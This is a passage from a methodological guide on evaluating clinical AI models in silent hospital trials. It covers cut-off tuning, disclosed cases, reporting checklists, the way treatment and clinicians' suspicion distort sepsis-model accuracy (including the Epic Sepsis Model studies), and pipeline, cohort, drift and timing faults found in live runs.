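Small changes in the cut-off can also affect many patients. When Bellibatlu and colleagues moved the cut-off, up to 49% of patients gained or lost a flag in one set of hospital records of people with diabetes.

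The solution is to keep the new cut-off unchanged and test it on a new group of patients, as SickKids did when it ran its kidney model silently a second time. In the London mammography study, the raised cut-off met the recall target at one screening service but not at the other among patients who arrived after the change.

The fresh block has to be large enough to measure sensitivity by itself, so tuning lengthens the study. If the team needs 100 cases to choose the cut-off and 246 to test it, the run will take 84 + 205 = 289 days at 2% prevalence. To save time, a team can choose the cut-off on older local records and use the whole silent run as the test, but the cut-off may then be out of date. Recalibrating the predicted risks also counts as tuning, as does rewriting a language model's prompt after reading its mistakes.

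### Scoring the cases that the team disclosed

If the study has an unblinding rule, a reviewer will have called the ward about some patients whom the software flagged and the clinicians missed. For these patients, the analysis should use the judgement that the clinicians recorded before the call, because any other choice can reverse or erase the result.

Suppose the team told the ward about 20 of the 50 patients whom only the model had found. The ward acted on this information, and the charts now show that the clinicians diagnosed all 20.

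| How the team treats the 20 patients | Found by both | Model only | Clinicians only | Clinicians' sensitivity | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the judgement before disclosure | 90 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 70% |
| Counts them as found by the clinicians | 110 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Leaves them out | 90 | 30 | 30 | 67% | 67% |

If the team takes the diagnoses from the final chart, the ten-point difference disappears and McNemar's statistic falls from 5.0 to zero. Excluding the patients whose cases were disclosed has the same effect, because the disclosure rule applies only to cases in which the model was right and the clinicians were wrong.

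A reviewer's call does not bias the comparison if the AI's and the clinician's answers were both already final. When a reviewer calls before the clinician has recorded an opinion, the team should run the analysis twice, counting such patients first as missed by the clinicians and then as found, and report both results.

Disclosure may also affect patients whom nobody called about. A radiologist who has received three calls about small bleeds may look harder for them, so the team should check whether the clinicians' sensitivity rose after the calls began. The calls can also distort the reference standard, since a patient whose finding was disclosed is more likely to have a further scan. The expert panel should review these patients under the same rules as everyone else.

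### What to report

Published evaluations often leave out basic facts readers need. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, only 29 of 131 studies of eye-imaging AI included a sample-size calculation, and only 35 reported the model version.

The right reporting standard depends on the tool. TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome, and researchers following it should explain and justify the size of their study. For a binary outcome, Riley and colleagues suggest stating the assumed prevalence, AUROC, calibration and spread of predictions, and the target width of each interval. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models.

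*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist, after consultation with more than 240 people. Several items on the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist apply directly to silent trials. Researchers should state whether they fixed each cut-off in advance or explored it afterwards, what the people who judged the reference standard could see, and how they handled missing and indeterminate results. They should also report any treatment that patients received between the AI's test and the reference standard, and disclosed cases fit naturally there.

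A study with a completed checklist can still be unsound. In one copy that researchers filled in for their own study, the entries for sample size and for the analysis of errors and bias are blank. A hospital reading a vendor's study should look at those two entries first, then check whether the number of patients with the condition, rather than the total number of patients, was large enough to support the claim.

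## Evaluating early-warning models when care changes the outcome

Hiding an early-warning model's output stops it from influencing care, but staff still treat the patients. If a doctor gives antibiotics in time to prevent sepsis (a reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail), a correct prediction of sepsis will look like a false alarm. The same can happen if staff see the hidden prediction and act on it.

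### What prevented events do to the results

Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate if nobody treated them early. Staff recognise and treat 60 of them, and prevent deterioration in 30. A model running silently flags 70 of the 100.

| | Patients | Flagged by the model | Events in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, event prevented | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Treated, event happened anyway | 30 | 25 | 30 |
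| Not treated | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The model's true sensitivity is 70%, but the study team can't calculate it because the record omits the events that care prevented. The record contains 70 events, of which the model flagged 45, so the team would report a sensitivity of 64% and count the 25 correct warnings about prevented events as false alarms.

The staff's measured sensitivity falls more than the model's. Staff recognised 60 of the 100 patients but only 30 of the 70 who had an event, so their sensitivity appears to be 43% instead of 60%. The model's advantage appears to be 21 percentage points instead of 10. If staff had prevented events in all 60 patients they recognised, their measured sensitivity would be 0%. Scoring a paired comparison on observed events therefore lowers the staff's score when they treat patients successfully.

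The model flagged 20 (50%) of the 40 patients whom staff did not recognise. This figure is the best guide to what the tool would add, because a warning about a patient who is already on antibiotics seldom changes anything. It will often be lower than the overall sensitivity, since patients whom staff overlook tend to be hard for a model too. In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024) found such a gap in 3,821 emergency visits by patients with sepsis. Their model flagged 97.5% of the patients whom staff had begun screening for sepsis within 30 minutes of triage, but 76% of the others.

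A real team cannot sort its patients as the table does. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that intensive-care records have no label for an event that staff detected and prevented. The team can classify flagged patients who received the relevant treatment and had no event as "treated, outcome unknown", then calculate the PPV twice, once counting them all as false alarms and once counting them all as correct warnings. The two values will often differ widely.

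Treatment also affects calibration. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, explain that a model built to predict risk without treatment will appear to overestimate risk in a hospital that treats patients effectively. The apparent overestimate is greatest among high-risk patients if staff treat them first. Treatment then brings their risk closer to everyone else's, so the model also appears worse at ranking patients by risk.

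Many models instead learn from patients who received ordinary care, so their scores estimate the risk under that care. A low score may mean that a patient is safe only because staff usually treat such patients quickly. If staff hold back treatment because of the score, the prediction stops being true. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* calls this the "prediction paradox". The protocol should therefore state which of the two risks the tool predicts before anyone measures its calibration.

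### How staff suspicion gets into the inputs

Early-warning models use the patient's record, much of which is a record of what staff have done. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and a lactate test, and a worried nurse may measure blood pressure every hour instead of every four and write a note about a possible infection. If patients with such entries often turned out to have sepsis in the training data, the model's score will rise when staff become worried. The prediction may then be accurate but give staff no new information.

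*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* distinguishes a model's reliance on clinicians' judgment from ordinary data leakage, in which a model receives information that did not exist at the time of the prediction. A lactate order, for example, is already in the record when the model runs, so neither a time-stamp check nor a silent run on live data will reveal the problem. The paper cites research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and care-team activity. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models performed almost as well as published models that used the full record.

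Deleting the orders from the inputs does not solve the problem, because the number and timing of blood pressure readings also reflect how worried the nurse was. Models that process written notes are probably affected more. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models could improve sepsis prediction by extracting a suspicion of infection from the notes. That would probably raise the AUROC, but the model would be relying on a suspicion that a doctor or nurse already had.

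A model that depends on orders and extra measurements prompted by staff concern may also fail where a hospital most needs it. On a short-staffed ward where nobody has yet thought of sepsis, those inputs will be missing and the score may stay low. A team should ask the vendor for a full list of inputs and mark those that exist only because staff acted.

### Comparing when the model and the staff noticed

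*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* proposes a test based on three times: when the model's score first crossed its alert threshold, when the patient's condition first became recognisable from the record, and when staff recognised it. The team infers the last from a sign chosen in advance, such as the first relevant test order.

Reviewers establish when the condition became recognisable by judging the record as it stood at fixed intervals, without seeing the model's output. Suppose they find no clear change at 08:00 but a clear change at 12:00, which means the condition became recognisable between those times. A doctor then orders a lactate test at 15:00, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 20:00. The meaning of the model's alert depends on when it came relative to these events.

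| Model first crosses its threshold | Interpretation | Hours before recorded sepsis | Hours before staff acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Predicted the change before it was recognisable | 13 | 8 |
| 10:00 | Could be prediction or recognition | 10 | 5 |
| 13:00 | Recognised the change before staff did | 7 | 2 |
| 16:00 | Alerted after staff had acted | 4 | −1 |

Lead time usually means the figure in the third column, the time between the alert and the recorded event. It is the sum of two parts:

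alert to event = alert to staff recognition + staff recognition to event

For the 16:00 alert, this is 4 = −1 + 5. The alert came four hours before the formal definition was met, but the doctor was five hours ahead of the definition, so the model gave no advance warning. The paper's appendix describes an extreme case in which clinicians correctly suspect every patient who will later develop a disease and order a test for each. An hour later, a model uses those orders to raise its alerts. It has an AUROC of 1.0 and a long lead time, but every alert comes after clinicians already suspect the disease.

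The choice of event can hide a similar delay. Sepsis-3, an international definition that many researchers use, counts a patient as septic when organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that alerts three hours before that onset could alert four hours after a clinician reading the same chart would have started antibiotics. However, people answering a survey may suspect sepsis more readily than those on a busy ward.

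Simple scores are also a useful comparison. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) compared a sepsis prediction model with three standard bedside scores in 60,507 admissions (*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*). They found that the model had better balanced accuracy than all three scores but took longer to turn positive than two of them.

The first-crossing test is a proposal without patient data behind it, and it has weaknesses. If the alert threshold is very low, almost every patient's score will cross it early, so the team must also report false alerts per patient-day. The comparison includes only patients whose condition staff eventually recognised, so the team must separately count the patients staff missed, who may have the most to gain from the tool.

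The result also depends on which sign researchers use to mark when staff first suspected sepsis. A diagnosis code entered at discharge will make the model's alerts look early, while a lactate test that the hospital orders for everyone with a fever may suggest that staff suspected sepsis before they did. The paper recommends repeating the analysis with several signs. In a paired study, researchers can do better by asking nurses at fixed times whether they are worried about each patient.

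### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap to Epic's reliance on billing codes to define sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709). Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had to look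 into 38 flagged stays to find one patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after staff had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They gave each stay the model's highest score up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier.

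| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria, so most of the "early" predictions in the middle row gave staff no early warning. Kamran and colleagues concluded that the model did not help identify patients before clinicians did, and suspected that this was partly because it used antibiotics as an input.

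The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects more than staff behaviour, because a model also has less information earlier in a stay. The typical record of a patient with sepsis contained 22 orders at the time of the first treatment order, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so staff behaviour may explain only part of the Epic model's drop.

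An AUROC below 0.5 is also odd, since it means that patients without sepsis tended to score higher than those with it. The scoring method may partly explain this. It used each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives a model more chances to produce a high one. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the others stayed more than 86 hours. A team that copies this method should compare patients over windows of similar length.

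Epic objected to the study. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence that it had benefited patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that performance varied between sites in an analysis of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital trains on its own patients to predict Sepsis-3. Its inputs still include medications and procedures.

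*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the PPV ranged from 13% to 26%. Among the patients the model caught, the median warning before staff acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median lead time was 10.3 hours before sepsis but only 3.4 hours before staff recognised it.

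These results are much better than the first version's, but clinicians saw the new model's alerts, while the old version ran silently. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to decide who had sepsis, so the design may have favoured the new version, though Wong and colleagues note that the sepsis rate did not change after the switch. They also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

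Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts between March and August 2024. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, and they concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis.

That conclusion is too strong. In this study, the Sepsis-3 analysis already stopped counting scores at the first culture or antibiotic, so excluding later scores removed almost nothing. When the researchers stopped at the first lactate order instead, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Some of that drop may come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis, since a measure of precision rose at the same time. Even so, 0.75 is far better than chance, and the scores before the lactate order probably carry some information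 that staff have not yet acted on.

The alert burden was still heavy. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, the model flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one flag in nine was correct. The median lead time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3, 4.5 hours under the US government's definition for hospital quality reporting, and 1.4 hours under its definition for surveillance.

Both 2026 studies are also open to verification bias, because researchers who use Sepsis-3 usually infer suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics. In the example of 100 patients, some of the 40 whom staff did not treat would therefore be left out of the sepsis count.

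### Remedies and what each one corrects

No single analysis corrects for both the events that care prevented and the predictions that reflect what staff already suspected. The main options give different results in the example of 100 patients.

| Method | Result in the example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Score against all observed events | 64% | Prevented events count as false alarms |
| Leave out treated patients | 50% | Describes only the patients staff did not treat |
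| Weight the untreated patients | 70% | Needs every reason for treatment to be in the record |
| Count only scores from before recognition | Depends on when each flag came | Prevented events still count as false alarms |
| Randomise who sees the alerts | Difference in events between the groups | Does not measure accuracy without treatment |

**Censoring at treatment** means the analysis stops following patients once staff treat them. In the simplest form, the team leaves treated patients out. Pajouheshnia and colleagues found in simulations that this gives the correct performance in untreated patients only if treatment is random. Staff treat the sickest first, so those who remain are at lower risk and more alike. The resulting 50% is wrong as an estimate of the true 70%, but it correctly measures the share of overlooked patients the model finds.

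Inverse probability weighting can recover the 70% by weighting untreated patients to also represent similar patients whom staff treated. In the example, staff treated 50 of the 70 patients the model flagged, so each of the 20 untreated patients counts as 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5 patients. Staff treated 10 of the 30 it did not flag, so each of the 20 untreated patients in that group counts as 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5.

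weighted sensitivity = (20 × 3.5) ÷ (20 × 3.5 + 20 × 1.5) = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

In practice, a team would estimate each patient's chance of treatment from the record. The method works only if, among patients with similar records, those who are treated are at no greater risk than those who are not. That fails when a nurse treats a patient for looking grey and nobody records it. It also fails if the hospital treats everyone above a certain score, because there are then no untreated patients with such scores to represent them.

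These conditions are hard to meet. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) considers censoring and weighting for a model that repeatedly updates a patient's risk, and reports that the study's data supported neither main assumption.

**Scoring before recognition**, as Kamran and colleagues did, shows whether the model is ahead of the staff. It needs only time stamps that a silent run should already have stored, but events that staff prevented are still missing from the data. Unlike the 50% figure, it includes patients whom staff treated. If 20 of the model's 50 flags on treated patients came before staff acted, the model was first for 40 of the 100 patients, counting the 20 it flagged whom staff never treated. For most silent runs, this should be the main analysis, reported alongside sensitivity among patients whose condition staff did not recognise.

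**Modelling untreated risk** means estimating what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. The team could refit the model with treatment as an extra input and then remove its effect. Pajouheshnia and colleagues warn that refitting can make the model look better at ranking patients than it is, and can hide errors unrelated to treatment. The estimate of untreated risk also depends on the estimated benefit of treatment. The study of sequential prediction evaluated its model mainly by assuming that its own estimates of treatment effects were correct, which its researchers acknowledge is circular.

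Randomising the treatment avoids most of these assumptions, because the untreated group shows what happens without it. A hospital could not withhold antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis to test software, but it could randomise a less urgent treatment, such as a phone call after discharge.

*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows how to evaluate models on both groups from such a trial. Averaging the AUROC of the treated and untreated groups can pick the wrong model, because it penalises a model for giving high ranks to the patients whom treatment helps most. The paper's method reweights the treated patients to resemble an untreated group, using the trial's own estimates of risk and benefit. In the paper's experiments, it chose the better model more reliably than using the untreated patients alone.

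**Randomising the display** means randomly choosing whether staff see the alerts while leaving treatment decisions to them, as Penda Health did in its Nairobi clinics. Patients whose alerts are hidden still receive ordinary care, so the comparison cannot show how accurately the model predicts what would happen without treatment. It can show whether the alerts lead to earlier antibiotics or fewer deaths, so it is a natural next step for a model that has performed well on scores recorded before staff recognised the illness.

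## What parallel runs have revealed about model errors

The problem of treatment preventing the predicted event mainly affects tools that forecast what will happen to a patient. Most faults uncovered by silent runs are more mundane. A model may receive images in an unfamiliar format, run on patients outside its intended group, or use a mistyped cut-off. It still returns a score, so the fault may go unnoticed until the study team compares scores with diagnoses.

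"Dataset shift" means any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. It includes several problems with different remedies, so a team whose model performs poorly has to work out which one is responsible.

| Fault | How it shows in the results | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input format or processing | AUROC near 0.5, or almost identical scores for everyone | Send old cases through the live route and compare their scores with the original ones |
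| Mistakes in rebuilding the model | Decisions that don't match the scores | Run the original model on the stored inputs |
| Wrong patients | Ages, diagnoses or numbers that differ from the development data | Score separately the patients whom the developers would have excluded |
| Missing or revised inputs | A modest fall in AUROC from the first month | Extract the same patients' data again later and rescore them |
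| Change over time | Predicted risks that drift away from observed ones | Compare two periods using the same data source |
| Unsuitable cut-off | A stable AUROC but more or fewer flags than expected | Plot the scores around the cut-off |
| Weakness in one group | Good overall results that hide extra misses or false alarms | Report each group with its interval and read the records |
| Late results | Accurate scores that arrive after the decision | Compare the time of each score with the time of the decision |

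### The kidney model that flagged every patient

Kwong and colleagues built the SickKids kidney model from 1,643 sets of ultrasound images of 294 children, including repeat scans. On a random fifth of the images, it had an AUROC of 0.90 and, at a cut-off meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. In the first silent run, the AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%.

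The published confidence interval around the 0.50 runs from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave practically every kidney the same score. If it had ranked the 136 obstructed and 387 unobstructed kidneys at random, the interval would have run from about 0.44 to 0.56. A change in the kind of patient seldom produces such uniform scores, because some children would still score higher than others.

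The flags alone could have exposed the fault within days. Based on its earlier results, the model should have flagged a little under half of these kidneys, so the chance of 20 flags in a row, on 20 unrelated children, was less than one in a million. A team can make this check without knowing any outcomes.

The researchers considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustment.

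The first changes were to the patient data. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Setting every age to zero gave 0.57, and setting every side to zero gave 0.54. Specificity stayed below 1% in all three versions.

The researchers then looked at the files. The development images had been JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When they saved the processed new images as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to 0.85, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 32%. JPEG discards some detail to make files smaller and PNG does not, so the model may have learned to depend on traces of the compression, though the result doesn't show exactly what it had been relying on.

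The researchers retrained the model on the original images and those from the first silent run, then tested it on 711 new kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91, the sensitivity 97% and the specificity 54%. A version that used only the images, without age or side, did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.92. The differences in age and side were real but contributed almost nothing to the failure.

It is less clear how much the retraining helped. The AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.91, but the patients had also changed, with the share of obstructed kidneys falling from 26% to 11%. The researchers did not report how the earlier version performed on the second group. Running both versions on the same new patients would have settled this, with little extra work in a silent trial. The original AUROC of 0.90 may also have been too high, because a random split of repeat scans can put images of the same child in both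 the training and test sets.

The main lesson is to test the pipeline before looking for differences between patient groups. Any two groups will differ in some way, and with enough data the difference will be statistically significant, so a team that starts with the patients will always find a possible explanation for the model's errors, even if it is the wrong one. The team can test the pipeline in an afternoon, without any diagnoses, by sending perhaps 50 old cases through the live system and checking that the scores match the original ones.

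The old scans need to be retrieved from the hospital's archive again, by the same route as new ones. At SickKids, rescoring the saved JPEGs would have given perfect agreement and missed the fault. The team should also compare the file type, image size and pixel value range of the first live images with those of the development set.

### Mistakes in rebuilding the model

Engineers often have to rebuild a model inside the hospital's record system, where a small slip can change who gets a flag. Bunney, Miller and colleagues, in *In Vitro to In Vivo Translation of AI for Clinical Use*, report several such slips from a silent pilot at Stanford. Patients who arrive in an emergency department with a possible heart attack should have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes. The tool estimates each patient's risk and decides who should have one.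 The researchers ran it silently for a short period, examined the data, corrected what they found and repeated the cycle. They found that:

- the tool ran on ineligible patients, including some under 18
- the cut-off had lost its fourth decimal place
- someone had entered "greater than" where the rule was "greater than or equal to"
- the monitoring report listed only the patients whom the tool had selected for an ECG
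- in 21 visits, the tool's decision did not match the risk it had calculated.

The effect of a lost decimal depends on how many patients score near the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.0125, dropping the last digit would also flag everyone who scored between 0.0120 and 0.0125, which could be a lot of people where most patients have a very low risk. The incomplete report was just as serious for the study, because a team that stores only the "yes" decisions cannot find the patients the tool missed, so it cannot calculate the tool's sensitivity.

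To confirm faults of this kind, a team can run the original model on the same patients and compare the two decisions case by case. After the corrections, the rebuilt tool and the original agreed on 96% of patients, with a kappa of 0.88. Bunney and colleagues traced the remaining disagreements to missing data and differences in the calculation. In a department with 200 eligible arrivals a day, 4% disagreement would still give eight patients a day a different decision from that of the model the developers had tested.

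Agreement shows only that the engineers copied the model faithfully. A faithful copy of a poor model would also score 96%, so the team still has to check the model's decisions against the patients' diagnoses.

### Running on the wrong patients

The Stanford pilot team found ineligible patients by looking at who had received a score. Cohort errors are harder to see when they are in the development data. Developers sometimes compare patients who definitely had a disease with patients who definitely did not, leaving out the unclear cases. A live run can't exclude those cases because nobody yet knows which they are. *DEPLOYR* describes silent deployment as a way to uncover this error.

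Suppose a team develops an appendicitis tool on 200 patients with the disease and 800 who clearly do not have it. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the tool raises 160 correct flags and 80 false alarms, for a PPV of 67%. Live use adds 400 people with unexplained stomach pain who turn out not to have appendicitis. If the tool wrongly flags 40% of them, it raises another 160 false alarms and its PPV drops to 40%, even though neither the model nor the disease has changed.

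To confirm the fault, the team lists every exclusion the developers made and checks whether staff could have known at the moment of prediction that it applied to a patient. The team then measures the tool's performance separately on the live patients who would have been excluded. If the tool performs as expected on everyone else, the developers' choice of cohort explains the fall in performance.

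A simple table of patient characteristics can also help reveal problems. In Stanford's silent run of 12 models that predict abnormal blood tests, patients who had a magnesium test were 62 years old on average, compared with 53 in the old records. A gap that large justifies checking the eligibility rules before blaming the model. The definition of the disease can differ too, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model, which relied on billing codes.

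### Incomplete inputs and the passage of time

All 12 of the Stanford blood-test models had a lower AUROC on live patients than on old records. The falls ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, averaging about 0.05. The models used the same data feed and many of the same patients, so the 12 results are not independent and the falls probably share a cause. The researchers suggest three possible causes: changes in the patients or their care, inputs that were in the data warehouse but not available live, and imperfect matching between the two data sources. The comparison cannot separate these causes, because the old records ended in 2021 and the silent run was in early 2023.

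Ötles and colleagues could separate the causes in the Michigan study of *C. difficile* infection, where the data feed accounted for the whole loss in AUROC. They found the opposite for calibration, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none). Lower scores are better.

| | Old year, warehouse | New year, warehouse | New year, live feed |
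|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The Brier score worsened by 0.026, of which 0.023 was due to the change of year and 0.003 to the data feed. A team that finds poor ranking might therefore check the data feed first, and one that finds poor calibration might first look for changes in patients and care. However, one study of one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

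The new year, from July 2020 to June 2021, was also unusual because the hospital had opened units for Covid-19 patients and other services had fewer admissions. Of the 8,070 inputs, 116 were significantly more or less common than in the year before, many of them medications or hospital locations.

The model's predicted risks were far too high in both years, although Ötles and colleagues describe its calibration as fair. Only 0.7% of patients developed the infection, so predicting a 0.7% risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's scores were 0.16 to 0.19. It may still be useful for ranking patients, but staff should not read its output as a probability.

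The researchers found two kinds of fault in the live feed. The first was inconsistent processing. Both databases received the same information about patients' locations in the hospital but converted it into codes differently. Engineers can fix this by using the same conversion program for both.

The second problem was that staff and laboratory systems keep revising the record. Doctors change the start and end dates of a drug, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Engineers could not supply information that did not exist yet, so the team changed the model's inputs, replacing medication orders, which doctors often cancel, with records of the doses nurses had given. These records arrive later than orders but seldom change.

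Comparing each patient's live score with the score from the warehouse data also shows where to look for errors. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9 and differed by 0.5 or more in only 46 admissions. In 41 of those, the live system had failed to run on many days of the stay. A team that repeats this analysis should wait about a month after the last discharge, because the researchers found that most changes to the warehouse data happen within 30 days.

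A report on a silent run can easily understate a fall in performance, as happened at Great Ormond Street Hospital. The hospital's model predicted whether heart patients would stay one to three days or longer. It was right for 88% of the 302 past cases in its test set but only 78% of 1,052 live admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the live results as consistent with the test set, although the error rate had almost doubled, from 12% to 22%.

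A change in the mix of patients explains little of this. Short stays are harder for the model, and the published figures imply they rose from roughly a quarter of the test cases to more than a third of live admissions. If the model had kept its test-set accuracy on each kind of stay, this change would have lowered its overall accuracy only from 88% to about 87%. But it got worse at both, correctly identifying 70% of short stays instead of 79%, and 82% of long stays instead of 91%.

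The study also reports that AI did better than a panel of six clinicians, but that comparison used 50 cases from the old records, and the advantage may not have held on live patients, where performance fell ten points. To find the cause of the fall, the hospital could extract the same 1,052 admissions again and rescore them, as the Michigan team did. Monthly results would also help, because a gap present from the first month points to the data feed or the choice of patients, while one that grows points to drift.

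### Cut-offs that no longer fit

A model can keep ranking patients well while its cut-off stops working. At Michigan, the researchers set the cut-off at the score that only 5% of patients had exceeded in 2018–19. Between that year and the live run, the AUROC fell by only about 0.01, but the PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. Staff acting on the flags would have had to deal with 38 flagged patients for every infection instead of 28. In the London mammography study, a cut-off based on images from around 2016 similarly produced far too many recalls.

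The EAGLE lung-cancer study suggests that a new scanner could push many patients across a cut-off without visibly changing the AUROC. The developers scanned 224 tissue slides on three makes of scanner and compared the scores. At the hospital that supplied the slides, the AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.88 on all three. But the correlation between scanners ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, and at 0.83 individual scores could still differ a good deal. EAGLE's strictest cut-offs are 0.004 and 0.999.

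The earliest sign of a problem is a change in the share of patients flagged each week, which a team can track without waiting for diagnoses. The team should then plot the scores of live and past patients side by side. A shift in the whole distribution suggests a change in equipment or processing, while a larger group of high scorers may mean that more patients are ill. Once diagnoses are available, the team can group patients by predicted risk and compare the predicted and observed rates in each group.

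### Groups in which the model does worse

In the second silent run at SickKids, sensitivity was high in every group with enough cases to measure it, but specificity ranged from 48% to 75%.

| Group | Specificity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling of the left kidney only | 48% | 43% to 53% |
| Swelling of the right kidney only | 60% | 50% to 71% |
| Swelling of both kidneys | 58% | 52% to 63% |
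| Boys | 53% | 49% to 57% |
| Girls | 59% | 50% to 68% |
| Postal area M | 50% | 45% to 56% |
| Postal area N | 75% | 25% to 100% |

The range looks wider than the evidence supports, because the 75% comes from a postal area with very few children. Without that area, the range is 48% to 60%. The gap between left-sided swelling and swelling on both sides is more convincing. The model gave false alarms for more than half of the unobstructed kidneys in the left-sided group, and each false alarm could lead to an unpleasant test.

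In Kwong and colleagues' table, specificity was 48% for left-sided swelling and exactly 50% for two postal areas, although they write that it was above 50% in every group and conclude that every group would benefit. Specificity above 50% would not establish a benefit anyway, because the benefit depends on how many tests the children would have had without the model.

Some of the groups on which models perform poorly are defined by clinical features rather than demographics. On past slides, EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.90 for samples from the original lung tumour but 0.75 for samples from sites where the cancer had spread. In a later set of slides, it did worst on samples from bone (0.71) and lymph nodes (0.74), and better on those from liver (0.83). The developers suggest that the surrounding organ distorts the tumour's appearance and that earlier treatment may have changed it.

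Reviewing individual cases can explain errors that overall results don't. Campanella and colleagues found that EAGLE's confident false positives tended to have a different mutation with related biological effects, for example in the gene ERBB2. Mutated tumours with low scores included samples that were mostly blood, loose cells without tissue structure, and tumours that looked unusual for the mutation EAGLE detects. These findings suggest practical rules, such as refusing to score a sample with too little tumour.

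### Results that arrive too late

An accuracy table does not show which predictions came too late to be useful. The STEP software records when each job finishes, partly so that a team can spot late results. To confirm that a result was late, the team needs a deadline, which is when staff make the decision the tool should inform. For the Stanford ECG tool, that is within ten minutes of the patient's arrival.

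If a tool has a sensitivity of 80% but 15% of its results miss the deadline, and lateness is unrelated to how ill the patients are, its useful sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. The loss may be greater in practice, because computer systems are often slowest on the busiest days. The team should report both figures.

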